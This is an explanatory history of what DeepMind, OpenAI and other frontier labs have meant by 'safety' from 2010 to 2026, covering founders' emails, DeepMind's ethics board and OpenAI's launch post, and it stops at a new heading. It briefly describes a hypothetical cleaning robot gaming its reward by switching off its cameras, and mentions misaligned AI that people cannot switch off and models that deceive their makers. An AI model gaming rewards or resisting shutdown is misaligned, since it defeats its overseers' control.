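# What frontier AI labs have meant by "safety", from DeepMind's founding in 2010 to 2026

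## Four meanings of "safety" and how to tell them apart

AI safety is a broad name for efforts to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The founders of five of these labs said they were acting for safety, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. Some feared that one company or person would control advanced AI, while others feared that nobody would be able to control it. Some meant preventing the harm a product can do after its public release. Some believed advanced AI was coming whatever they did, so careful people should build it first.

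DeepMind is the oldest of the five labs. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It is now called Google DeepMind. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in December 2015, with founders including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. People who had worked together at OpenAI started the other three labs. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues and in 2021 started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Musk left in 2018 and launched xAI in 2023. Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

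All five aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something beyond it. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but the labs' definitions differ. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable, and people might be unable to switch off a misaligned superintelligence.

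### Where the phrase came from

The term "friendly AI" came before "AI safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, coined it for a superintelligent machine that would reliably act on human values. The University of Louisville, in a *Q&A* (2024), credits its computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with coining "AI safety" in a 2011 publication, though he called the field he was proposing "AI safety engineering". The new term kept much of the old one's meaning. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, challenged scientists to build systems that would provably keep their "human-friendly values" even as they rewrote themselves.

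*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the phrase a more practical meaning and its technical agenda. The paper dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and noted that public discussion often called this subject "AI safety". Its running example is an office cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own cameras. If it is rewarded only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase on the way. The paper sorted such failures by where the design goes wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may have the right one but find it impractical to check often. Even with a good objective, the robot may learn badly, for instance by trying a wet mop on an electrical socket.

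*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made two exclusions that mattered later. The six researchers said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they left it out as a different class of problem. They also left out superintelligence because they thought they could discuss accidents productively without it. People inside the labs helped write this definition of safety. John Schulman was already at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, went on to co-found Anthropic.

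It is debatable why researchers worried about extinction adopted such mild vocabulary. *Alignment and safety, part one*, by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, attributes it to an effort from around 2015 to make the fear of extinction respectable by grouping it with problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. On that account, "AI safety" became so diluted that those worried about extinction had to coin "AI existential safety" for their subject. This is one participant's recollection, but the term is vague. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found no consensus on what belongs to the field. Some researchers count any work meant to reduce harm from AI, some count only work on catastrophes from future systems, and some treat the field as a branch of safety engineering.

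Academic definitions of this sort do not fully match what the labs have said. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines a system as safe if it avoids causing *unintended* harm. This leaves out the harm done when a chatbot helps a fraudster exactly as the fraudster intends, or when a government uses an obedient AI to stay in office forever. Lab founders have described preventing both kinds of harm as "safety".

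### The four senses

The table separates four things that founders and their companies have meant by "safety". Each is named after the danger to be prevented.

| Sense | The danger | Who or what causes it | The remedy | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power sense | One company, person or state controls advanced AI | People who command a system that obeys them | Spread the technology, its benefits, or the say over its use | A small group can impose its will on everyone else, even though the machine works perfectly |
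| Misalignment sense | A highly capable AI pursues goals its makers did not intend | Faulty objectives or training; nobody need mean any harm | Research on alignment and control, and a readiness to wait for it | The system acts against people and they cannot correct or stop it |
| Release sense | Misuse, accidents and harm to users | Malicious or careless users, product defects, hasty launches | Testing, limits on access, monitoring, gradual release | A released system helps with a crime or injures users in a way its maker could have foreseen |
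| Race sense | A careless or hostile developer reaches advanced AI first | Rival labs or states | Keep a careful developer in the lead | The careless developer wins, or the careful one turns careless in order to win |

The power and misalignment senses are easy to confuse because both involve somebody losing control. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates them. The "control problem" is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the "political problem" is how to get the people whom such AI empowers to use it for the common good. Solving only the control problem could make the political one worse, because a would-be dictator wants a machine that obeys perfectly. Musk had roughly this fear about DeepMind. In a 2017 email, which the newsletter Internal Tech Emails (2026) lists among the documents from Musk's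 lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever reminded him, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship."

The race sense is the only one of the four without a harm of its own. A careless rival that won the race would be dangerous because it would build a misaligned machine, sell a harmful product, or seize power. Anyone who argues that a careful lab must win therefore needs to say which of these harms that lab would be careful to avoid.

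A single document can contain all four meanings. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to stay "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared compatible values, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first. That last pledge is the least self-serving version of the race sense, because it accepts that a careful developer other than OpenAI could win.

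### Three kinds of openness

Much of the argument between people who use "safety" in these different senses has been about openness, a word that also has several meanings. It can mean publishing research, so that others learn how a system works. It can mean publishing code or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that others can run and alter the system themselves. It can also mean sharing the benefits of AI, for instance through a cheap product, while the company keeps the system to itself. Bostrom's longer list includes openness about data, safety techniques and an organisation's goals. He pointed out that a lab can be open in one respect and closed in another.

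OpenAI's early language mixed these meanings together. In its mission statement for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) collected from public filings, OpenAI wanted to help build "safe AI technology", to make AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and to share openly as part of a larger community. In private, Sutskever had already distinguished sharing AI's benefits from sharing the science. In January 2016, about three weeks after the launch, he wrote to Musk and others that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, "but it's totally OK to not share the science".

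Who ends up in control depends heavily on the kind of openness a lab offers. A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up some control and cannot take the weights back, whereas a lab that offers a free chatbot gives up none. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) presented the future as a choice between power held by a few and power spread among people. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that this omits another option, many competing providers. If giving users access counts as spreading power, OpenAI can stay at the centre and still call the result decentralised.

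### Where the remedies collide

Publishing everything is the most direct way to pursue safety in the power sense. In a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, Musk said the best defence against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom argued that this makes the control problem harder to solve. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a long lead can wait six months, but one with rivals a few weeks behind will lose its lead. The same applies to a safe design that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Bostrom expected that, with enough developers competing, at least one would go ahead without safeguards.

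Supporters of openness reply that many AI systems of similar strength would hold one another in check, so no single failure could do much damage. Bostrom thought this "quite problematic". Competition among humans did little to protect other hominid species, and labs that copy the same published code may copy the same flaw. He conceded that the balance could hold under certain assumptions, with AIs pursuing different goals and a state strong enough to police them. Those assumptions are demanding, and publishing code does not help create such a state.

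Publishing also doesn't always spread power. If computing hardware is scarce, free algorithms leave the advantage with whoever already has money and machines, though that may be a fairly large group. If hardware is plentiful and only one clever idea is missing, a small team that finds it could combine it with published research and pull ahead of everyone. Bostrom still thought that, overall, openness makes a monopoly by one developer less likely, but he was much less sure of this than Musk sounded.

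The release sense of safety is in tension with openness for a simpler reason. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this for a copy on somebody else's machine. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours openness where developers and governments can manage the risks, but warns that without the ability to monitor and respond to misuse "even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety". It also observes that models with published weights catch up with closed ones within a few months. A lab that withholds its weights may therefore gain only a short delay, though that can be enough time to prepare defences.

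The race and misalignment senses of "safety" conflict over how fast to develop AI. Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem, and every lab that speeds up to stay ahead gives its rivals a reason to do the same. But Bostrom's six-month example also contains the best argument for racing, since only a developer with a comfortable lead can stop without being overtaken. That argument depends on whether the leader would really use its lead to stop. A lab that promises to stop but then finds a competitor close behind faces the same pressure to continue that winning the race was supposed to remove.

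The race and power senses also conflict, though less obviously. If a careful developer wins by a wide margin, only one company holds advanced AI, which is the outcome that safety in the power sense is meant to prevent. People who trust that company may not mind, but the founders of its rivals did, and that is a good part of why this report covers five labs.

Some remedies do serve more than one meaning of safety. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and an organisation's goals was plausibly good for both present and future people, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. That kind of openness helps against misalignment without giving rivals a finished system, and it makes a secret grab for power harder. Testing a model before launch can also show both whether it tends to deceive its makers and whether it would help someone commit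 a poisoning. A lab can do a fair amount of useful work before it has to choose between the meanings, which it must do when someone proposes to publish a model's weights or to wait.

### Safe for whom, from what, by what means?

Scholars of international relations had the same difficulty with "national security". Building on a 1952 essay by Arnold Wolfers, Baldwin (1997) argued in *The concept of security* that the term is of little use until the speaker specifies security for whom, for which values, from what threats, by what means, at what cost, and over what period. He did not think every use of the term had to answer all of these questions, but he warned that if security covers every threat to anything a state values, it becomes nearly the same as the national interest and no longer helps anyone choose between policies.

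Three of those questions are enough to sort most statements about AI: safe for whom, from what, and by what means? OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, uses two senses of safety in consecutive paragraphs, and a quick reader could easily miss the change. "We believe the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed," the company wrote. This is the power sense, because the people to protect are the public at large, the threat is a few companies, governments or individuals, and the means is distribution. In the next paragraph, the company wrote that powerful systems "must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". This is the misalignment sense, because the threat is the machine and the means is control over it.

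The best-known statement on the subject is harder to classify. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it as heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sutskever, Legg and two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, also signed. By the time The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, but Meta's leaders had not.

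The statement concerns everyone's safety, since extinction would kill everyone. The danger it names is extinction "from AI", which most naturally means a misaligned superintelligence but could also include a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen. The statement therefore also covers the extreme end of the release sense. It doesn't specify any means beyond "mitigating" the risk. One signer could conclude that the labs should stop, and another that his own lab must hurry to beat a reckless one. The statement is therefore compatible with the race sense, though it doesn't mention it.

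The statement leaves out the power sense of safety. Its only measure is whether humanity survives. A world in which one company or government used AI to rule permanently, with the population alive and well fed, would count as a success by that measure, and so would a world full of AI-assisted fraud and biased hiring software. The organisers knew they were leaving out such harms. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that industry and governments were already grappling with, and asked them to "also" confront the threat to human existence.

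According to TechYes, a news site, the organisers kept the text to 22 words so that signatories would not disagree over it. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to bring extinction within the range of acceptable public debate. A list of remedies would not have helped with that and would have put off some signatories. This is strategic ambiguity, wording left open so that people with different aims can support it. It made the statement an effective signal that the three chief executives took the danger seriously, or were at least willing to say so in public, but the statement is close to useless for predicting what any of them would do next. Baldwin's question about cost is the one I most wish the signatories had answered, and the statement does not address it.

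### What words can show about motives

Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's *manifest* concept, which its members believe they are using, and its *operative* concept, which governs how they apply the word in particular cases. Mission statements and interviews are evidence of the manifest concept. Readers have to infer the operative concept from what a lab published, delayed or refused to do in the name of safety. Even a perfect match between the two would not prove sincerity, because a policy can serve both a principle and a commercial interest.

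Publishing research is the clearest case. Bostrom noted that talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since papers build their reputation. This gives a lab a reason for openness "quite independent of any altruistic concern". In a January 2016 email, right after saying that OpenAI need not share the science, Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". The email shows that at least one founder had a second reason for openness, but not that the public talk of openness was false.

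Private emails reveal more about motives than launch posts do, but their senders were also trying to persuade someone, and many of the emails became public because a party to a lawsuit found them useful. OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's message in the main text of a post answering Musk's claims, and ended the quotation at "not share the science", just before the words about recruitment. The post also cited Musk's reply, "Yup", as proof that he had understood the plan, but the reply does not show how much of the message he was agreeing to.

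## 2010 to 2015: DeepMind and the fear of a machine beyond control

Shane Legg, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The next year he answered a written questionnaire about the risks of AI. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

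Legg was asked how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI". He expected people to die out eventually whatever happened, so he separately considered the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI. He put that at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. People who repeat those numbers tend to leave out the condition that the AI was badly built. Legg thought prolonged suffering was unlikely because, if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of humans, "I think it would do so pretty efficiently".

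This is the misalignment sense of safety, in which the danger doesn't depend on a dictator or criminal using the machine. Legg had worried about misalignment before he co-founded DeepMind. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described a talk that Legg gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. Legg's last slide, which Wood called the climax, set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

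Legg also thought that fear of AI could be dangerous. He said that too few people knew about the risk, but that wider awareness "could well be a double edged sword". By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic" and begin an arms race. He wanted much more money for work on the risks but warned that money alone would not help much and might make things worse. If he was right, people had a reason to work on the problem quietly.

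### Why build the thing you fear?

Another question in the questionnaire was whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg replied that this was "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because researchers did not agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work. He asked how anyone could make a thing safe without understanding what it was. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying in advance, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

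Legg did not say that researchers should therefore start building, but he had come close in a 2009 blog post about how to fund safe AGI. He imagined a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop the ones that made no progress. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. The focus would shift to making a team's design as safe as possible only once that team began to make serious progress towards AGI.

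One reader of the interview objected that a concrete understanding of AGI "is not the same as trying to build an AGI". The reader suggested that researchers could study a range of possible designs, verify that the range was safe, and only then explore within it. The objection is fair, because Legg's premises show that safety work needs knowledge of how AGI would operate, and building AGI is only one way to get that knowledge.

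Later research partly supports both sides. In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues predicted several failures of a cleaning robot they had not built, which supports the reader's view. But they drew those failures from the learning methods researchers were using by then, and someone theorising about AGI in the abstract a decade earlier would probably have missed many of them. Verifying a whole range of designs in advance would also have been extremely hard, and the reader did not explain how to do it.

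A bigger problem with Legg's plan is that it requires a team to notice that it is close to AGI and still have time to change course. A hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days or months, could leave no time to do so, and Legg did not rule one out. He suspected that the people who understood the first human-level system would scale it up themselves, and that the machine would then improve itself. That self-improvement, he said, "could be very fast, could be impossible".

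The arms race he warned about would make the timing worse. Companies and governments are most likely to become alarmed when one team visibly pulls ahead, so that team would have to slow down just as others sped up. The plan works best if nobody else is close, which makes it easier to see why his co-founder Demis Hassabis wanted only one team.

### A motto with no word for safety

DeepMind said little of this in public. The earliest datable wording of its motto is on its web page *Who We Are*, archived on 13 October 2014, several months after the sale to Google. The motto, "Solve Intelligence", appears under the heading "Our Mission", followed by a sentence about combining machine learning and neuroscience "to build powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". The page doesn't mention safety, risk or ethics.

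A longer version of the mission is to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. EA Forum's *DeepMind* traces that wording to a profile of Hassabis in The Observer in February 2016. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's 1843 magazine, Hodson wrote that the mission had been the same since Hassabis founded the company on 15 November 2010. That may well be true, but Hodson was writing nine years after the founding. Google DeepMind now describes its work as building AI "safely and responsibly", wording that was added later.

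The motto fits Legg's chicken-and-egg argument. If nobody can make AGI safe before understanding intelligence, then safety is one of the problems to solve afterwards, along with disease and climate change. DeepMind also had a reason to be discreet. Hodson reported that it wanted to proceed carefully so as not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI, and that some of its researchers complained about the layers of approval needed to publish. Neither point proves that the founders left safety out of the motto on purpose, since wanting a short slogan that attracts scientists would be enough to explain the omission.

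Hassabis talked freely about the danger in private, which helped him raise money. In about 2012 he visited the rocket factory of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, where Musk explained that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. According to *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, Musk sat silent for almost a minute and then put $5 million into DeepMind so that he could monitor it.

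Peter Thiel, the American investor who supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million, did not share the worry. He had said in 2009 that he feared a robot uprising less than he feared the technology would take too long to arrive. But DeepMind's introduction to Thiel came from Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for years. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reported that all three DeepMind founders had some connection to Yudkowsky and believed their understanding of the risks made them "uniquely positioned to protect the world".

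That belief already contains the race sense of safety, because someone who thinks he understands the danger and most developers don't has a reason to get there before them. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in fearing AI and building it. He said the technology would bring huge benefits, so the goal was to "mitigate the downsides", not to stop or pause.

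### One team on one project

Hassabis imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre to create a safe superintelligence, according to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind based on more than thirty hours of interviews with him. He often compared this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He liked to point out that DeepMind's first office was by the London pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. At a launch event for the book (*CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Council on Foreign Relations), Mallaby recalled that Hassabis ended this story by saying "we are the new Manhattan Project".

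The argument for a single team is an extreme version of Bostrom's argument for a long lead. A team with no rivals can spend as long as it likes on safety, or stop altogether if something looks wrong. The best researchers would all work together, including on safety, and none would have to guess what a competitor was hiding. If the team kept its work private, it might also avoid the panic that Legg feared. Mallaby describes this as a belief in a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level.

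The idea alarmed people because a singleton is what safety in the power sense is meant to prevent. The plan protects everyone from a badly made machine but requires them to trust whoever directs the team. Musk later complained of a philosophy of "one mind to rule the world", and Sutskever's remark about an "AGI dictatorship" came from the same fear. Some of Musk's evidence was poor. According to Mallaby, he called Hassabis an evil genius partly because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

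The worry applies even if Hassabis had good intentions. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for keeping scientists in control of what they make, because the American government decided where to drop the bomb the physicists had built. A secluded team with a superintelligence might have no more say over its use than the physicists did.

Legg made a different objection in his 2009 post. He had been criticising the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, which he understood to believe that only a centrally coordinated project could produce safe AGI. Legg thought that relying on a single project "spells almost certain failure", so he wanted to fund several teams. A year before DeepMind was founded, then, one of its founders had publicly argued against a plan much like the one another founder would pursue. The two positions partly overlap, because several teams under one parent organisation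 would still leave the parent in charge, and Legg's version also assumes that the parent can tell the winning team to stop and make its design safe.

How sincere Hassabis is about safety is a matter of judgement. Mallaby, who spent far more time with him than other reporters have, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis "really does care about safety, genuinely, sincerely". But Mallaby never interviewed Altman, so his book covers DeepMind's side of the rivalry in more depth. Hassabis later came to favour an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A review of the book in The Wire counts this proposal among a series of failed attempts to govern AI. It was at least a better answer to the question of who should control AI, since CERN belongs to its member states.

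### The board that came with the sale

At first, Hassabis told employees that DeepMind would remain independent. According to Metz and colleagues, he believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Then large companies began bidding for AI researchers. After Google paid $44 million for a company consisting of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and two of his students, Hassabis decided that he had to sell DeepMind.

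The founders set two conditions for any buyer. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI. Google accepted and bought the company in January 2014 for about $650 million. Facebook had offered the founders more money but, according to Metz and colleagues, would not agree to the conditions.

The founders insisted on the safety conditions and seem to have given up money for them, but they also wanted a buyer with a great deal of computing power, which Google had. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis went to see Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, mainly to put pressure on Google. Over dinner, Hassabis tested Zuckerberg by praising augmented reality and 3D printing, and lost interest when he found that Zuckerberg was as excited about those as about AI. Musk also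 tried to buy the company, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk lacked the computers.

A contract gave the second condition legal force. Hodson, relying on a source familiar with the deal, reported that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement gave an Ethics Board, rather than Google, control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist.

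The agreement has "safety" in its title, but a panel that decides who may use a working AGI does a lot to limit people's power and little to prevent misalignment. Suleyman later explained that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, should not use AGI for their own ends. He was worried about a machine that did exactly what they told it to do. DeepMind's founders therefore also took safety to mean limiting the power AGI could give people, and they applied this to their own buyer nearly two years before OpenAI existed.

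The board may not have been a good remedy. A second source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on it. If so, the board was independent of Google but hardly of DeepMind, and the agreement moved the decision from one small group to a panel that included another. Outsiders could not check, because the companies kept the members' names secret. Suleyman had said in 2015 that he wanted to publish them. When someone asked him what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight, he replied that he had said exactly the same thing to Page (Nature World News, 2016).

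Legg ranked AI above every other danger of the century, but Suleyman's public emphasis in these years was quite different. At a Bloomberg conference in 2015, he called talk of existential risk "a real distraction" from the core questions of ethics and safety. Business Insider reported that he told the audience DeepMind was building AI "to empower humanity, not destroy us", with limits and controls to prevent harm. That is closer to the release sense, in which safety is a property that engineers design into a system before people use it. Suleyman may have been reassuring the public while the board dealt with the larger fear, or he and Legg may have disagreed.

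### August 2015

The board first met on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX, with Musk and Page both present. The two had fallen out the month before at Musk's birthday party in California, where Page described a future in which humans merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed, with the best one winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life.

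Their quarrel mattered to the board because it joined two of the fears, misalignment and concentrated power, which for Musk were now nearly the same problem. He was afraid that a machine would wipe people out, and he now believed that the man who controlled the leading AI lab would not much mind if it did. Even a perfectly obedient AI would not reassure him if its owner was content to see humans replaced.

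The meeting led to a rival lab rather than to oversight of DeepMind. Musk and another guest, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, heard DeepMind's plans, and within months both were backing OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was furious. He had invited the two men in good faith, and in his view they "used what they had heard to double-cross him". Mallaby adds that for people who believed in a single project, the founding of OpenAI was like the Fall in the Garden of Eden.

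The meeting itself probably didn't turn Musk into a competitor. He was already bitter that DeepMind had rejected his bid in 2014. Metz and colleagues place the dinner with Altman that led to OpenAI only a few weeks after the birthday party, so Musk may have been thinking about his own lab before the board met. But the episode exposes a weakness in the board's design. A board can't judge a secret project without hearing its secrets, and the people with enough knowledge and money to be useful members were also the most able to start a competitor.

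By December 2016, Suleyman was playing down the need for the board. According to Nature World News, he said that DeepMind was "decades away" from the risks the board was first meant to address. Google was putting together a group of academics, economists, lawyers and policy researchers to work on the ethics of AI, though only three or four people were focused on it. In 2011, Legg had given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, which was now twelve years away. Unless Legg had since changed his mind, two of DeepMind's founders disagreed about whether the danger was near enough to plan for.

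Hassabis meanwhile tried to get DeepMind out of Google, in a long negotiation called Project Mario. The 2014 agreement covered only AGI, and Google could do what it wanted with everything else. In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health division, which gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or products, and DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent. Hassabis's attempts to leave Google failed, and he disliked that Mallaby gave them a whole chapter. DeepMind, which he had once promised to keep independent, now builds Google's main AI models.

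## 2015 and 2016: OpenAI and safety through openness

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then running Y Combinator, a Californian firm that invests in start-ups. Altman compared the threat with an engineered virus, as Legg had done four years earlier. He thought the virus was more certain to come but unlikely to kill everyone.

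In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he discussed regulation as a remedy. He complained that people talked a lot about the dangers of machine intelligence and very little about how to reduce them. He thought this was partly because superhuman machines were probably still decades away, and partly because the problem looked harder the longer anyone thought about it.

### Someone other than Google

Three months later, on 25 May, Altman proposed another remedy in an email to Elon Musk. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through a nonprofit and the researchers earning what they might at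 a start-up. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." Internal Tech Emails published the exchange from the papers in Musk's lawsuit.

This is the race sense of safety, but Altman didn't say what Google would do wrong. Google might build a machine that nobody could control, or it might control the machine and use it for its own benefit. His blog posts suggest that he feared a machine nobody could control. The nonprofit only helps with the danger of selfish use, because a misaligned machine is just as dangerous when the whole world owns it. Altman also asked only for "someone other than Google", without specifying that the developer should be careful.

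Hassabis had compared DeepMind to the Manhattan Project too. Both men wanted to gather the best scientists in one place and differed mainly over who should own the result.

The dates also weaken Hassabis's complaint that Musk double-crossed him after the August board meeting at SpaceX, because Musk had agreed to an outline of the new lab by 24 June, seven weeks earlier.

### The distributed future

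Altman sent the outline in an email, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces with the founders' other released correspondence. The mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". "Safest" here has the power sense, describing a society in which no single owner has the AI. Altman left open how the AI itself would behave.

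In the next sentence he wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement", an engineering term for one that a design must satisfy from the start. He didn't say which dangers he meant. He began the sentence with "More generally", so he was probably thinking of something broader than distribution. Judging by his February posts, it was most likely misalignment.

The rest of the plan did not distribute control widely. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This group of five prominent men from one industry was hardly broader than DeepMind's ethics board. Altman also expected an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, so he had not settled on full openness.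 He wanted to delay a public letter on regulation until the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

On 20 November Altman added a rule that the board must consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The rule would be in the bylaws, and the researchers' contracts would refer to it. The board would consist of Altman, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. This rule applies the release sense of safety to the largest possible harm. But the board would control only what left the lab, not what researchers built inside it, and a misaligned superintelligence might do its damage before anyone asked to release it.

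Musk's reply did not address the rule. He wanted the lab to be independent of YC and doubted that a nonprofit was the best structure. OpenAI published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) to document those doubts. The exchange is also the best early evidence that the founders meant to withhold some technology.

### Writing the launch post

The founders wrote their announcement partly to recruit researchers. Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Musk in November that it should appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He wanted people to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company winning, and thought this was also the best way for the new lab to become a leading one. Musk wanted the public to root for the lab as well. On 8 December he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

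That day Musk and Altman each drafted the opening paragraphs, about an hour apart. Three days later OpenAI published a third version.

| Text | On spreading AI | On concentrated power | "Safe" or "safely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's draft, 8 December 2015 | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | The power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated" | Absent |
| Altman's draft, 8 December 2015 | "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" | AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" | Absent |
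| Launch post, 11 December 2015 | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" | Absent from the opening | "Safely", as a limit on distribution |

Both drafts express the power sense of safety. Musk's draft also expressed a hope that AI would evolve towards "the future desired by the sum of humanity", the closest either draft came to describing what goals an AI should have. The published version omitted that phrase and the explicit warning about concentrated power, and included a new word, "safely". No released email shows who added it.

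In the published sentence, "safely" describes how widely OpenAI would distribute AI, not how it would build it. The founders still wanted to spread the technology, but only until doing so became dangerous. This combines the power sense of safety with a limit from the release sense. They didn't say where the limit was or who would judge it, although Altman had left that judgment to the board three weeks earlier.

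The word "safely" later disappeared from the post. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the post on launch day with the word still in it. Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* quoted it moments after publication, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. But the copy on OpenAI's website in June 2026, still dated 11 December 2015, reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and no form of the word "safe" remains in the post.

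OpenAI may have made the change within a week. On 17 December the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the sentence without "safely" in an essay attacking the company's plan. But he joined two sentences with an ellipsis, so he may have cut the word himself.

Further down, the founders wrote that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", a passing reference to both misalignment ("built") and misuse ("used"). They also expressed a mild version of the race sense of safety, writing that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest.

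OpenAI promised less openness than many readers thought. It said it would share any patents with the world, but researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", which left room for exceptions. Higginbotham (2015), reporting the launch for Fortune, presented this as a guarantee that OpenAI would make any advances public.

### Many AIs against Dr. Evil

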